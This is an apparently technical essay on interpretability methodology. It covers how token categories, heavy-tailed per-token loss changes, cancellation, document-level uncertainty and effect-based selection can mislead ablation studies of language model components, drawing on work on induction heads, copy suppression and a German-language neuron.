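The 82% is the mean of the nine figures for H3, Hyena and RWKV. In a further comparison at 1.4 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens, Hyena's share was only 40.3%.

A model can have a small share and still be poor at recall. At 360 million parameters, the convolution without gating had by far the poorest recall in absolute terms, trailing attention by 1.90 nats on recall tokens, while RWKV trailed by only 0.65. The convolution's share was smaller because it also did much worse on the other tokens.

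This comparison does not involve ablation. The models differ in their architecture and in everything they learned with it, so the gap cannot show which component of the attention model handles recall. The formula still applies to ablation studies if the ablated model replaces the weaker model and the intact model replaces the attention model. G(C) is then the average effect of the ablation on the category, and the share is the fraction of the total damage that falls in that category. The share means little when the total is close to zero, which can happen when an ablation helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

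Arora and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to an ablation in reverse, adding three attention layers to a convolutional model and letting attention act only at selected positions. The next token is not available when the model runs, so the selection rule had to use only the context. They chose every position whose current token had already occurred in the sequence. At about 360 million parameters, this closed 85% of the gap on recall tokens, reducing the loss from 1.79 to 0.86 nats. With attention at randomly chosen positions, the loss was 1.82. The context-based rule also lowered the loss on other tokens from 2.44 to 2.35 nats, an improvement that measuring only recall tokens would not have shown.

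### A rule that uses only the current token

In 2022, a group of researchers studied the induction heads of a small model with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. They used a context-based rule to choose which next-token predictions to count. A prediction counted if the last token of the context was on a whitelist, regardless of what the next token was.

They built the whitelist by comparing two simple ways of predicting the token B after A. One used bigram statistics, meaning how often B follows A across the whole corpus. The other adjusted those statistics to the text at hand. If A had already occurred in the text m times with B after it and n times with something else after it, then

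log-odds of B = log-odds from bigram statistics + β × (m − n)

where β is a constant that sets how strongly the earlier occurrences count.

Suppose that β is 1, that B follows A 1% of the time in general, and that in this text B has followed A three times and another token has followed A once. The log-odds of B rise by 2, its probability rises from 1% to about 7%, and the loss on it falls from 4.61 to 2.67 nats. If the next token is instead one that also follows A 1% of the time in general but has not yet followed A in this text, m is 0 and n is 4, so its log-odds fall by 4 and the loss on it rises from 4.61 to about 8.60 nats.

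The researchers averaged both losses over the occurrences of each token A. They added A to the whitelist if the adjusted prediction had the lower average loss by more than a small margin. A token therefore qualified only if, across the corpus, the adjustment reduced the total loss on hits by more than it increased the total loss on misses.

The next tokens influenced which current tokens made the list, but they did not affect which positions counted once the list was complete. The researchers stressed that they had not checked whether induction was useful in any particular example. The list did not depend on the losses of the model they were studying, which avoids selection on the effect. But the rule did not require the current token to have appeared earlier in the text, so the category was even wider than all recurrences of A and included places with nothing to copy.

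To measure what the induction heads contributed, the researchers used a form of resample ablation, replacing the heads' output with their output on an unrelated text. The average loss on the whitelisted positions rose by 0.053, from 0.160 to 0.213. This average includes hits, misses and places where the current token was new, so it measures the heads' net benefit across these positions. The benefit on the hits alone may well have been larger.

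They then used the 0.053 difference to score explanations of how the heads work. Their method, causal scrubbing, feeds the real text only into the parts of the computation that are important according to the explanation, and feeds unrelated text into the rest. If the explanation is right, the loss should stay near 0.160. If it leaves out everything that matters, the loss should be near 0.213. The loss recovered is how far the loss falls from 0.213 toward 0.160, as a percentage of the 0.053.

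The usual account of induction, in which a head matches the current token to an earlier occurrence and copies what came next, recovered only 35% of the loss. More detailed accounts recovered up to 91%, and a more specific one that the researchers preferred recovered 89%. Letting the heads compare the last three tokens instead of one raised the loss recovered from 62% to 76%. In "X A B … X A", the repeated "X A" is stronger evidence that B comes next than a repeated A alone. A rule that checks only whether A recurred puts both cases in the same category, although the head may behave differently in them.

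The researchers noted that the loss recovered was lower when they evaluated the explanations on all tokens instead of the whitelisted ones. They expected other ways of choosing the whitelist to give similar results but did not report a comparison.

### The same rule on different text

Anyone can apply a written rule to new text, but the share of tokens it selects may change. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) reused the recall rule from 2023. They compared ordinary attention with linear attention, which compresses everything the model has read into a memory of fixed size, in models of about 340 million parameters. They kept the threshold of 1,250 occurrences per 10 billion tokens, but only 1.7% of their tokens qualified, compared with the original 6.4%.

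To find out why, they applied the rule to two collections of text with two tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens). One collection, FineWeb-Edu, consists of educational web pages. The other was the Pile without several parts, which made up about a quarter of the original and were left out mostly for copyright reasons.

| Text | Tokenizer | Recall tokens | Tokens completing any repeated bigram |
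|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama-2 | 1.7% | 22.7% |
| FineWeb-Edu | GPT-2 | 2.4% | 19.9% |
| Pile (partial) | Llama-2 | 3.8% | 40.8% |
| Pile (partial) | GPT-2 | 4.3% | 43.7% |

With the same tokenizer, the Pile has about twice as many recall tokens as FineWeb-Edu, partly because it contains more code and scientific papers. Arora and colleagues had found that repeated bigrams are especially common in such text, because programmers reuse variable names and scientists reuse technical terms.

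On FineWeb-Edu, switching from the Llama-2 tokenizer to the GPT-2 tokenizer reduces the number of repeated bigrams but increases the number of recall tokens. GPT-2 has a larger vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for Llama-2), which probably spreads the same text over more distinct bigrams, so more of them fall below the threshold. The threshold removes about 90% of the tokens that complete a repeated bigram.

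The choice of threshold also changes the size of the effect. For bigrams below the threshold of 1,250, Arora and colleagues found that Hyena and RWKV trailed attention by about 1.8 points of perplexity at 350 million parameters. For bigrams that occurred only once in training, they trailed by 12 and 13 points. The size of the category also seems to have changed within the study, because the losses reported for the 1.4-billion-parameter models imply that recall tokens made up about 11% of the text there.

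The main finding held when the text changed. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's comparison, the four kinds of linear attention had losses 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than ordinary attention on recall tokens, while the differences on all other tokens ranged from −0.02 to +0.04 nats. However, recall tokens accounted for a much smaller share of the overall gap. Applying the formula to their results gives roughly 7%, 16% and 20% for three of the architectures. The fourth predicted the text better than ordinary attention overall, so there was no gap to divide. These percentages are rough because the published losses are rounded, but they are far below 82%. The comparison used newer architectures and had fewer recall tokens, and both changes reduce the share.

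Lindqvist and Orvieto then tested whether the difficulty came from repeating a token or from the cue before it. They looked at rare tokens on their second appearance in a text and split them by whether the preceding token was the same as the first time. If the first appearance was at least 512 tokens back, linear attention trailed by 0.52 to 0.85 nats when the preceding token matched, and by only 0.02 to 0.20 when it didn't. Both groups consist of repeated rare tokens, so repetition alone cannot explain the difference. An ablation study of an induction head could use the same comparison, because a head that depends on a matching cue should matter more in the group that has one.

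*Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) makes the rule stricter by counting a repeated rare bigram only if its first token has not appeared between the two occurrences. In a text with "Dr. Seuss", then "Dr. Watson", then "Dr. Seuss" again, the last "Seuss" satisfies the original rule but not this one, because "Watson" followed the most recent earlier "Dr." The stricter rule limits the category to tokens that the latest match predicts correctly. It also excludes cases in which the context offers competing answers and a head that copies from the latest match would make the prediction worse.

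### Weighting tokens by measured benefit

A rule based on repeated bigrams identifies places where the earlier text could help a model, but not whether the model used that text. *Latest Exact Match Attention* measures this by replacing the earlier occurrences of the bigram with random tokens and recording how much the loss rises. Over the longest distances, its new architecture had only a slightly lower loss on the repeated bigrams than an existing recurrent model, but the earlier occurrences lowered the new architecture's loss by 0.9 nats and the existing model's by only 0.3. So two models can predict a category of tokens about equally well and still differ in how much they use the context.

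Lindqvist and Orvieto used a similar measurement to change how their models learn. They compared the probability that a model gives to the correct next token when it can read the full context with the probability it gives when it can read at most 512 tokens. The benefit of the long context for token i is

bᵢ = ln pᵢ(full context) − ln pᵢ(short context)

A token got extra weight in training if this benefit was more than 1 nat and the short context contained at least 128 tokens. The weight was eᵇ, where b is the benefit in nats, capped at 5, so a benefit of 1.2 nats gave a weight of about 3.3. All other tokens had a weight of 1. This method finds useful context that any bigram rule would miss, including paraphrases and the "cheaper" phone example.

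The weights depend on the model as well as the text. Lindqvist and Orvieto point out that a token gets no extra weight from a distant cue that the model has not learned to use. The bigram rule has the opposite weakness, because it counts the token whether or not the model can use the cue, and also counts tokens that the model could have predicted without the cue.

The difference matters for ablation studies that compare models or stages of training. Suppose researchers follow an induction head from the start of training and measure its ablation effect on tokens that benefit from long context. Early on, this category would leave out most of the repeated names because the model cannot yet use the repetition, but later it would include them. The average effect could change because the head has changed, the category has changed, or both. A bigram rule would select the same tokens throughout training.

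*Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) applied the original recall rule to newer recurrent models and found that the differences between them grew with the distance between the two occurrences of a bigram. But in the Pile, most recall tokens came within 100 tokens of the earlier occurrence, so a recall category that ignores distance mostly measures short-range copying. A category based on the benefit of text more than 512 tokens back excludes most of that copying.

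### Testing an explanation on a subset

The researchers who built the whitelist tested their explanations only on the positions it selected. They defended this by arguing that testing an explanation on a subset of tokens is equivalent to testing, on all tokens, a weaker explanation that makes no claim about tokens outside the subset.

The arithmetic supports them. Suppose whitelisted positions make up 10% of the text. An explanation that covers only those positions leaves the model running normally on the other 90%, so the loss there doesn't change. Replacing the heads' output on the whitelisted positions raises the loss there by 0.053, which raises the average over the whole text by 0.0053. The improvement from a good explanation shrinks by the same factor, so the percentage of loss recovered, which is the ratio of the two, is the same either way.

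Christopher Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to research on narrow sets of text, including much of the work on causal scrubbing. He wants to know whether models will be safe in situations unlike those researchers have examined, and one of his main worries is that explanations will hold on one kind of text and fail on others. He described an informal study of how language models do arithmetic, in which he ran them only on arithmetic expressions and quickly found patterns. When he went back to the full range of training text, the components that had seemed to do arithmetic were doing other things, and often mostly other things.

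Olah's explanation was superposition, in which a model uses the same components for several unrelated purposes. A narrow set of text may show only one of those purposes. He worried more about being misled by this than about failing to explain everything a component does. For a narrow task, he leaned towards training a small model on that task alone, because the explanation would then at least be more likely to be true of that model.

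He did not think induction heads were a bad case of this problem. After looking informally at many random examples, he believed most of the heads mainly do induction. He took the simple account's low score as a sign that researchers had described the heads too crudely, not that the heads did many unrelated things.

The argument about weaker explanations and Olah's objection are compatible because they concern different claims. A test on whitelisted positions is enough to show that these heads lower the loss by 0.053 on those positions. It cannot establish that they are induction heads, which is a claim about what the heads do in general, because a weaker explanation would get the same score whether the heads did nothing on the other tokens or something entirely different. The lower score on all tokens suggests that the heads did do something on the other tokens that the explanations failed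 to capture.

A target-based rule narrows the test further. If researchers had kept only the cases where copying was right, an explanation that described the heads as copying indiscriminately could have scored well, because it would never have been tested on a case where copying was wrong. The whitelist at least included such cases.

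## How a few tokens can produce a category's average

After assigning tokens to categories, researchers usually report only the mean effect of the ablation on each category. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a typical set of results for an ablation that removed information about each token's position from the output of a group of attention heads. The loss rose by an average of 0.028 nats on tokens inside numbers, 0.016 on tokens that begin a word and 0.002 on punctuation, and it fell by 0.006 on tokens that continue a word.

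The 0.028 could come from a rise of 0.028 nats on every number token, or from a rise of 2.8 nats on one number token in a hundred and no change on the rest. In the second case, the heads would matter a great deal for a few numbers and not at all for the others.

### Loss has no upper limit

The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so the loss grows without limit as p approaches zero. If an ablation lowers the probability of the right token from 0.001 to 0.000001, the loss rises by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, even though the model would almost never have produced that token either way. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 is about a hundred times larger as a change in probability, but it raises the loss by only 0.12 nats. It would take about 59 such drops to add as much loss as the one low-probability token.

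The loss on a token cannot go below zero, so an ablation can lower it by at most the intact model's loss on that token. If that loss is 0.1 nats, the ablation can lower it by at most 0.1 nats but can raise it by any amount.

Many tokens in ordinary text start out with a loss this close to zero. In *When Mean CE Fails* (CE is cross-entropy, another name for the loss), Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) measured the losses of a small model on simple children's stories. The loss was below 0.1 nats on 26.3% of tokens and above 10 nats on 0.4%. The mean was 1.44 and the median 0.61. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) used long worked solutions to problems. About 55% of tokens had a loss below 0.1 before the model trained on such solutions, and about 75% did afterwards.

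### High losses and large rises

A token can have a high loss even if the ablation doesn't affect it. Suppose a category has 1,000 tokens, and the ablation raises the loss by 0.002 nats on 990 of them and by 3 nats on the other 10.

| Group | Tokens | Loss, intact | Rise in loss | Share of intact loss | Share of total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Hard | 390 | 4.00 | 0.002 | 99.3% | 2.4% |
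| Affected | 10 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.3% | 93.8% |

The ten affected tokens account for nearly all of the rise in loss, even though nearly all of the intact model's loss comes from the hard tokens. After the ablation, the affected tokens have a loss of 3.5 nats, which is still below the hard tokens' loss of about 4. A researcher who looked for the ablation's damage by ranking tokens by loss in the ablated model would find 390 hard tokens at the top, none of which the ablation had noticeably changed.

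Even the total loss can come mostly from tokens with lower losses if there are enough of them. Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, added up the losses for each word in a large sample of educational web pages. The 20,000 rarest words had a loss of between 11 and 13 nats per occurrence, depending on the size of the model's vocabulary. But the 2,500 most frequent words accounted for nearly 75% of the total loss, because they make up about three quarters of the text.

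Averaging percentage rises is misleading here too. The mean percentage rise is 18%, and two thirds of it comes from the easy tokens. The ratio of the means, which is the average rise divided by the average intact loss, is only 2%.

The same choice affected a published result. Researchers had proposed that a certain set of attention heads lets GPT-2 complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They tested this by ablating the other heads and calculating how much of the gap between the scores of the two names remained. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compares two ways of doing the calculation:

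- Ratio of means: average the gap over all prompts, with and without the ablation, and then divide.
- Mean of ratios: divide for each prompt, and then average the percentages.

The mean of ratios was much higher. On a few prompts the percentage was in the tens of thousands, probably because the intact model's gap, which is the divisor, was close to zero. The heads reproduced the model's behaviour on average but failed to on many individual prompts.

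### Measuring concentration

The mean rise in loss for the invented category is 31.98/1,000, or about 0.032 nats. The table compares it with an even category, in which the loss on each of the 1,000 tokens rises by 0.032 nats.

| Summary | Concentrated category | Even category |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Median | 0.002 | 0.032 |
| 95th percentile | 0.002 | 0.032 |
| Trimmed mean, without the top and bottom 1% | 0.002 | 0.032 |
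| Share of the total held by the top 1% | 94% | 1% |
| Effective number of tokens | 11 | 1,000 |

The median is the middle value when the effects are sorted by size, and the 95th percentile is the value that 95% of them do not exceed. Both are 0.002 in the concentrated category because the large rises affect only 1% of the tokens, and a percentile reflects large effects only if enough tokens have them.

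A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the tokens at each end and averages the rest. Trimming 1% at each end removes all ten affected tokens and gives a mean of 0.002, while trimming 0.5% removes only five and gives 0.017. When the effect is concentrated in so few tokens, the trimmed mean depends mostly on how much the researcher trims.

The top-share curve avoids having to choose a single cut-off. For each k, it gives the share of the total rise that comes from the k largest rises:

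S(k) = (sum of the k largest Δᵢ) / (sum of all Δᵢ)

Each point on the curve is the share-of-gap formula applied to the k most affected tokens. In the example, the most affected token holds 9% of the total, the top five hold 47% and the top ten hold 94%. The curve then almost levels off, and the top 100 still hold 94%. For a category whose tokens are all affected equally, the curve is a straight line.

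The effective number of tokens condenses the curve into one figure:

N = (Σ Δᵢ)² / Σ Δᵢ²

If k tokens have equal rises and all others have none, N is k. For the invented category, N is 31.98²/90.004, or about 11. Political scientists use the same formula to count the effective number of parties in a parliament, where two large parties and several tiny ones count as little more than two. Because the formula squares the rises, N is most sensitive to the largest ones. Adding a token with a rise of 30 nats to the category would reduce N from 11 to about 4.

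All of these summaries count every occurrence of a word separately. A researcher could instead average the effects for each word and then average over the words. If the ten affected tokens are ten different rare words and the other 990 are repetitions of 90 common ones, the mean over words is (10 × 3 + 90 × 0.002)/100, or 0.30 nats, more than nine times the mean over tokens.

The choice between averaging over tokens and averaging over vocabulary entries can change a conclusion on real data. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained models on film reviews with different amounts of weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training. Increasing weight decay from 0 to 1 raised the average loss over tokens from 0.051 to 0.068 nats. When each vocabulary entry counted equally, the average rose more, from 0.066 to 0.163, because the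 loss increased mainly on rare tokens. Someone asking whether a component matters for French words in general may want the average over distinct words, while the average over tokens measures how much the component lowers the loss on French text.

### Rises and falls that cancel

Effects of opposite sign can cancel out and make a component look unimportant. Suppose that the ablation also lowers the loss by 3 nats on ten of the hard tokens. The rises now add up to 31.96 nats and the falls to 30, which leaves a net rise of 1.96. The mean, the median and the 1% trimmed mean are all 0.002, and none of them shows that the loss changed by 3 nats on twenty tokens.

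The concentration measures also break down. The ten largest rises amount to more than fifteen times the net total, and the effective number is 0.02. Researchers should therefore add up rises and falls separately and calculate a top-share curve for each. The part of the change that cancels is

1 − |rises − falls| / (rises + falls)

where both sums are positive. It is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. Here it is 0.97.

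In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) dealt with cancellation when searching for important components. Testing every component of a large model takes too much computation, so they used a fast approximation to estimate each component's effect on each pair of prompts. They averaged the absolute values of these estimates so that the search would not miss a component that helped on some prompts and hurt on others. This average does not show whether a component makes predictions better or worse, which requires summing the helpful and harmful effects separately.

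### A head that suppresses copying

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found both concentration and cancellation in attention head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. The head does roughly the opposite of an induction head. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again, and lowering its score makes "war" more likely.

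To find where the head mattered most, the researchers ran GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText, a reconstruction of its training text. They replaced the head's effect on the output with its mean and ranked the predictions by how much the loss rose. The top 5% accounted for half of the head's loss-reducing effect. If a category of 1,000 tokens had the same top share and the loss fell on none of them, the effective number would be at most 190. So the head's effect is much less concentrated than the effect in the invented category, but still far from even.

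They then took a sample from the top 5% and counted a prediction as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

1. Before the head acted, one of the model's ten most likely next tokens had already appeared in the text. To check this, they converted the vector at that layer into predictions as if it were the final one.
2. The earlier occurrence of that token was one of the two tokens the head attended to most.
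3. The token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most.

In the sample, 80% of predictions met all three conditions. The other half of the effect is spread over the remaining 95% of predictions, which the sample did not cover, so the head could have been doing something else there.

The researchers therefore designed an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression, and ran it on all the text. An attention head's output is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens. They kept only the contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model's prediction at that layer ranked most likely to come next. From each of these, they kept only the part that lowers that token's own score. They replaced the other contributions with their means.

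They measured the result by KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the next token and is zero if they are identical. The share of the head's effect that the mechanism explains is

1 − (average divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (average divergence with the whole head ablated)

Both divergences are from the intact model's predictions. Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the effect over all the text. The researchers also sorted the predictions into 100 equal groups by how much ablating the whole head changed them. In the group that changed most, copy suppression explained 88.1% of the effect.

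The 76.9% is a ratio of means, so it gives most weight to the predictions that the head changes most. Copy suppression also explains the head's effect best on these predictions, so it probably explains less than 76.9% of the effect on a typical prediction, where the head does little.

KL divergence depends on the probabilities of all possible next tokens, while the loss depends only on the correct one's. When McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with the loss, copy suppression explained 82% of the net change but only 45% of the average absolute change, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the net figure. In the 1% of predictions with the most extreme changes in loss, copy suppression explained 73.3% of the absolute change, so the 45% figure is low mainly because of the many predictions on which the head makes little difference.

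The head harmed almost as many predictions as it helped. Most heads in the model's last three layers had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions. Two heads made most predictions worse, although their average effect was beneficial. A component can therefore have a positive mean effect without helping on most tokens.

The 76.9% may be generous. The same ablation preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, although none scored as high as this one. A stricter version calculated the head's attention only from how strongly the model was predicting each earlier token, and explained 25%. Extending it to closely related words, such as "prison" and "prisons", and fitting an adjustment for each token raised this to 61%. Copy suppression is probably the head's main role, but the head also does other things.

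### Counting documents rather than tokens

When a few tokens produce most of the mean, the mean varies a lot between samples. Suppose 1% of all French tokens are like the ten affected ones. A random sample of 100 French tokens then has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The mean is 0.002 if the sample contains none, 0.032 if it contains one, and 0.062 if it contains two.

The large effects may also come from the same few documents. Suppose the 1,000 tokens come from 20 documents, 50 from each, and all ten affected tokens are in one document, which repeats an unusual name. Without that document, the mean would be 0.002. But a researcher who includes it and treats the tokens as independent would get a standard error of 0.009 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.013 to 0.050, which looks like good evidence of an effect.

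Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for this kind of problem. It was meant for comparing two language models on the same test questions when the questions come in related groups. In an ablation study, the two models are the intact and the ablated one, the questions are tokens and the groups are documents:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over documents of (Σ over the document's tokens of (Δᵢ − mean))² )

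The inner sum adds the deviations within each document before squaring them. If the large rises are all in one document, their deviations add together. The standard error for the example is then 0.029, about three times larger, and the interval runs from −0.025 to 0.089. If ten different documents had one affected token each, the standard error would be 0.007. Both cases have the same 1,000 effects and the same values for all the summaries in the earlier table.

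Miller found differences of this size in practice. Accounting for the grouping made the standard error 3.05 times larger on a reading test with several questions about each passage, and 1.88 times larger on mathematics problems translated into several languages.

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which needs many documents. An interval that extends below zero makes little sense in the example, because no token improved. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that intervals based on this approximation fail with fewer than a few hundred data points, and shows that the problem remains when researchers adjust for groups. Even a million tokens don't make the interval reliable if the effects come from a handful of documents.

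A common alternative is to resample whole documents, a form of the bootstrap. *GatedV* (2026) describes the steps for comparing two model designs, and they carry over directly to ablation:

1. For each document, add up the differences in loss and count the tokens.
2. Draw as many documents as there are in the original set, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
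3. Divide the summed differences by the summed token counts.
4. Repeat the draw 2,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the interval.

Step 3 matters when documents contain different numbers of category tokens, because averaging the document means would give a document with two French words as much weight as one with two thousand. *Objective vs. Search* (2026), which compares tokenizers, draws the same documents for both models so that differences in document difficulty cancel out. An ablation effect is already a difference on the same token, so resampling the effects does this automatically. A study that uses fixed-length stretches of text instead of documents can resample those. *Squeezing the Cache, Preserving the Truth* (2026) does so because tokens in one stretch share earlier text and style, and resampling single tokens would make the interval too narrow.

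In the example, about 36% of the draws omit the document with the unusual name, and the interval runs from 0.002 to 0.092. The interval correctly shows that the data are consistent with both a negligible mean and a fairly large one. But the bootstrap can only draw from the documents already collected. If none of the 20 had contained an affected token, every draw would have given a mean of 0.002 and the interval would have had zero width. Researchers should therefore report how many documents contain the large effects. They can also leave out one document at a time to see how far the mean moves.

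### Percentiles and the loss curves of single tokens

Recent studies of training have also found that the mean loss can differ from the loss on a typical token. Guo and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 120 invented facts, tested it on new phrasings of the questions, and tracked its loss on the right answers over twelve passes through the training data. Between the fourth and the last pass, the mean loss rose by 60%, from 0.216 to 0.346 nats, but the share of wrong answers rose by only about three percentage points and the median loss stayed close to zero. The worst predictions caused the rise in the mean. Many of these were on fill-in-the-blank questions, where the model predicted a question mark even though it could give the same facts when the question was phrased differently.

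In another experiment, small models learned to imitate the predictions of an existing model, their "teacher". Some learned from the teacher's probabilities for all tokens, and others from only its five most likely tokens at each position. Training on only the top five lowered the median loss from 0.632 to 0.525 but raised the mean from 1.489 to 1.708. It also raised the share of tokens with a loss above 10 nats from 0.6% to 2.9%. A language model that graded short stories gave higher grades to those from the model with the lower median loss.

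The mean was sometimes a better guide than the median. In the experiment with invented facts, choosing the version of the model with the lowest median loss gave 84.8% accuracy, while choosing the one with the lowest mean loss gave 87.7%, the best available. For ordinary models that differed only in size, learning rate or length of training, the mean and the median gave the same ranking in 96% of pairs. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the median and the 95th percentile alongside the mean.

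Their percentiles describe losses, but an ablation study needs percentiles of the per-token changes in loss. If an ablation raises the loss from 1 to 2 nats on half the tokens and lowers it from 2 to 1 on the other half, every percentile of the loss stays the same, although the loss on every token has changed by 1 nat.

The average loss during training is also a poor description of individual tokens. It declines smoothly, following a power law. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed nearly level, dropped over a short period, and levelled off again. Different tokens dropped at different times, many more of them early than late, and adding up these steps reproduced the smooth curve. The same pattern appeared when the researchers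 varied the amount of data or the size of the model, up to about six billion parameters.

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reports that, in a different family of models, the curves for single tokens were noisy and had no obvious shape in common, although power laws fitted a substantial fraction of them well. The studies disagree about what a single token's curve looks like, but in both, the average follows a regular curve only when many dissimilar curves are combined. The same could be true of a component's mean ablation effect over training. A steady increase might mean that every token gradually comes to depend on the component, or that a few more tokens suddenly do so at each stage.

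### Does training make the mean the right measure?

The mean ablation effect is the correct measure of a component's total contribution, however unevenly the effect is spread. Training minimises the mean loss, and multiplying each category's mean effect by its share of the tokens and adding the results gives the effect on that loss. Medians don't add up in this way. In the invented category, the median times the number of tokens is 2 nats, while the actual total is 32.

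The training objective also gives a reason to expect concentrated effects. A component that reduces loss by 3 nats on 1% of tokens lowers the mean as much as one that reduces it by 0.03 nats on every token, so minimising the mean does not favour components whose benefit is evenly spread.

But readers can easily take "this neuron matters for French" as a claim about French tokens in general, which concerns the distribution of the effects, not their total. In the invented category, the ablation raises the loss on 99% of tokens by 0.002 nats, a sixteenth of the mean increase.

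Another weakness of the argument from training is that training minimised the intact model's loss, not the ablated model's. Li and Janson's results on the name-completion task suggest that much of the damage from standard ablations can come from misleading or unusual activations rather than missing information. If this damage gives a few tokens extremely low probabilities, those tokens could account for most of a category's mean. Repeating the ablation with a different replacement value is a useful check, since large rises in loss on the same tokens both times are less likely to be artefacts.

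A component can be important even if its median effect is low. Suppose a component supplies the surname when a French news story mentions someone for the second time. Such tokens are rare, so the median effect on French would be close to zero even if the model depended on the component for every one of them. The mean effect over all French tokens would be small but real, and the most accurate claim about the component would be about repeated surnames.

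## Choosing tokens because the component matters on them

If a component helps on only a small share of tokens, researchers may want to find those tokens and measure the effect there. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) did this in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model for a neuron whose activation distinguishes German text from English. They ablated the neuron by fixing its activation at its average on English text, which removes the signal that the text is German. In the fully trained model, this raised the loss on German text from the European Parliament by over 10%, and the loss on a set of 189 German trigrams (sequences of three tokens) by over 100%.

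Tokens count towards the 10% based only on their language and source. But Quirke and colleagues selected the trigrams partly by the effect of ablating the neuron, which raised the loss on them.

### How three filters raise a percentage

Quirke and colleagues searched for places where ablating the neuron caused a large rise in loss by way of later layers. They then kept trigrams that met three conditions:

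1. The total rise in loss was large.
2. The loss was low with the neuron intact.
3. The indirect effect was larger than the direct effect.

The indirect effect is the part of the neuron's influence that passes through later layers. To measure it, they left the neuron unablated but set the later layers to their values from the ablated run.

Six invented tokens show what such conditions do to a percentage. All figures are in nats.

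| Token | Loss, intact | Direct rise | Indirect rise | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| C | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| F | 2.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Over all six tokens, the total loss rises by 1.7 nats from 15.0, or 11%. Keeping only tokens whose loss rises by at least 0.5 nats leaves C, D and E, where the total rises by 1.7 nats from 6.0, or 28%. If C is also dropped because its intact loss is high, the rise is 1.1 nats from 1.0, or 110%. If E is also dropped because the effect on it is mostly direct, the rise is 0.6 nats from 0.5, or 120%.

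The low-loss condition makes the most difference here because it shrinks the loss by which the researcher divides the rise. Tokens C and D have the same rise in nats, so any difference between their percentages comes from that divisor. The other condition, that the indirect effect exceed the direct effect, sets a minimum rise for each token. If the two effects add up, a token with a direct effect of 0.4 nats passes only if its total is above 0.8. This condition does not always raise the percentage, because it can also remove tokens with large rises, such as one with a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of 0.5.

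Quirke and colleagues also report that the rise on the trigrams comes mainly from the indirect effect, but the same condition guaranteed this result, because they had kept only trigrams for which it was true. For the direct effect, they also used a set chosen without the neuron: frequent German tokens that are not frequent in English. They calculated from the model's weights that the neuron strongly raises the scores of these tokens and hardly changes the scores of frequent English ones. This result applies to frequent German words, because they chose the tokens only by frequency and language.

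They also tested each trigram after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German tokens, to check that the effect came from the trigram and not from the passage around it. However, they discarded some trigrams based on the results, so the test was also another round of selection.

Quirke and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure "cherry-picks n-grams where the German neuron matters" and made no general claim about n-grams (sequences of a fixed length, such as trigrams). They were confident that predicting such sequences is an important function of the neuron, though perhaps not its only one. The trigrams are good evidence that the function exists. Its importance depends on how much of the total rise in loss on German text falls on such sequences, and that share can't be measured from trigrams selected because the neuron matters on them.

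### The argument, step by step

A reader who forgets the caveat may reason like this:

1. The researchers chose these tokens because the ablation raised the loss on each of them by at least 0.2 nats.
2. The average rise on these tokens is at least 0.2 nats.
3. Therefore the component matters for this kind of text.

The second statement follows from the first because an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. It would be true of any component for which the search found at least one token. Measuring the average therefore adds no evidence beyond what the researchers used to build the set.

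The conclusion also refers to "this kind of text", but the premises establish only that the effect on the tokens is large. If we replace "this kind of text" with "tokens on which the effect is large", the conclusion becomes that the component matters on the tokens where it matters.

Even if nearly all of the selected tokens turn out to be German, the component may not matter for German in general. Suppose that a text has a million tokens, of which 100,000 are German, and that 900 of the thousand tokens with the largest effects are German. The selection is then 90% German, but it contains only 0.9% of the German tokens. The average effect on the other 99.1% could be zero or even negative. To show that the component matters for German in general, a researcher would need evidence that German tokens have large effects, not just that most tokens with large effects are German.

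### A component with no pattern

A hypothetical component whose effects are unrelated to the text can show how large an average effect selection alone can produce. The effect of ablating it on each token is drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, so the component helps on half of all tokens and harms on the other half. Its average effect on French, code, verbs or any other kind of text is zero.

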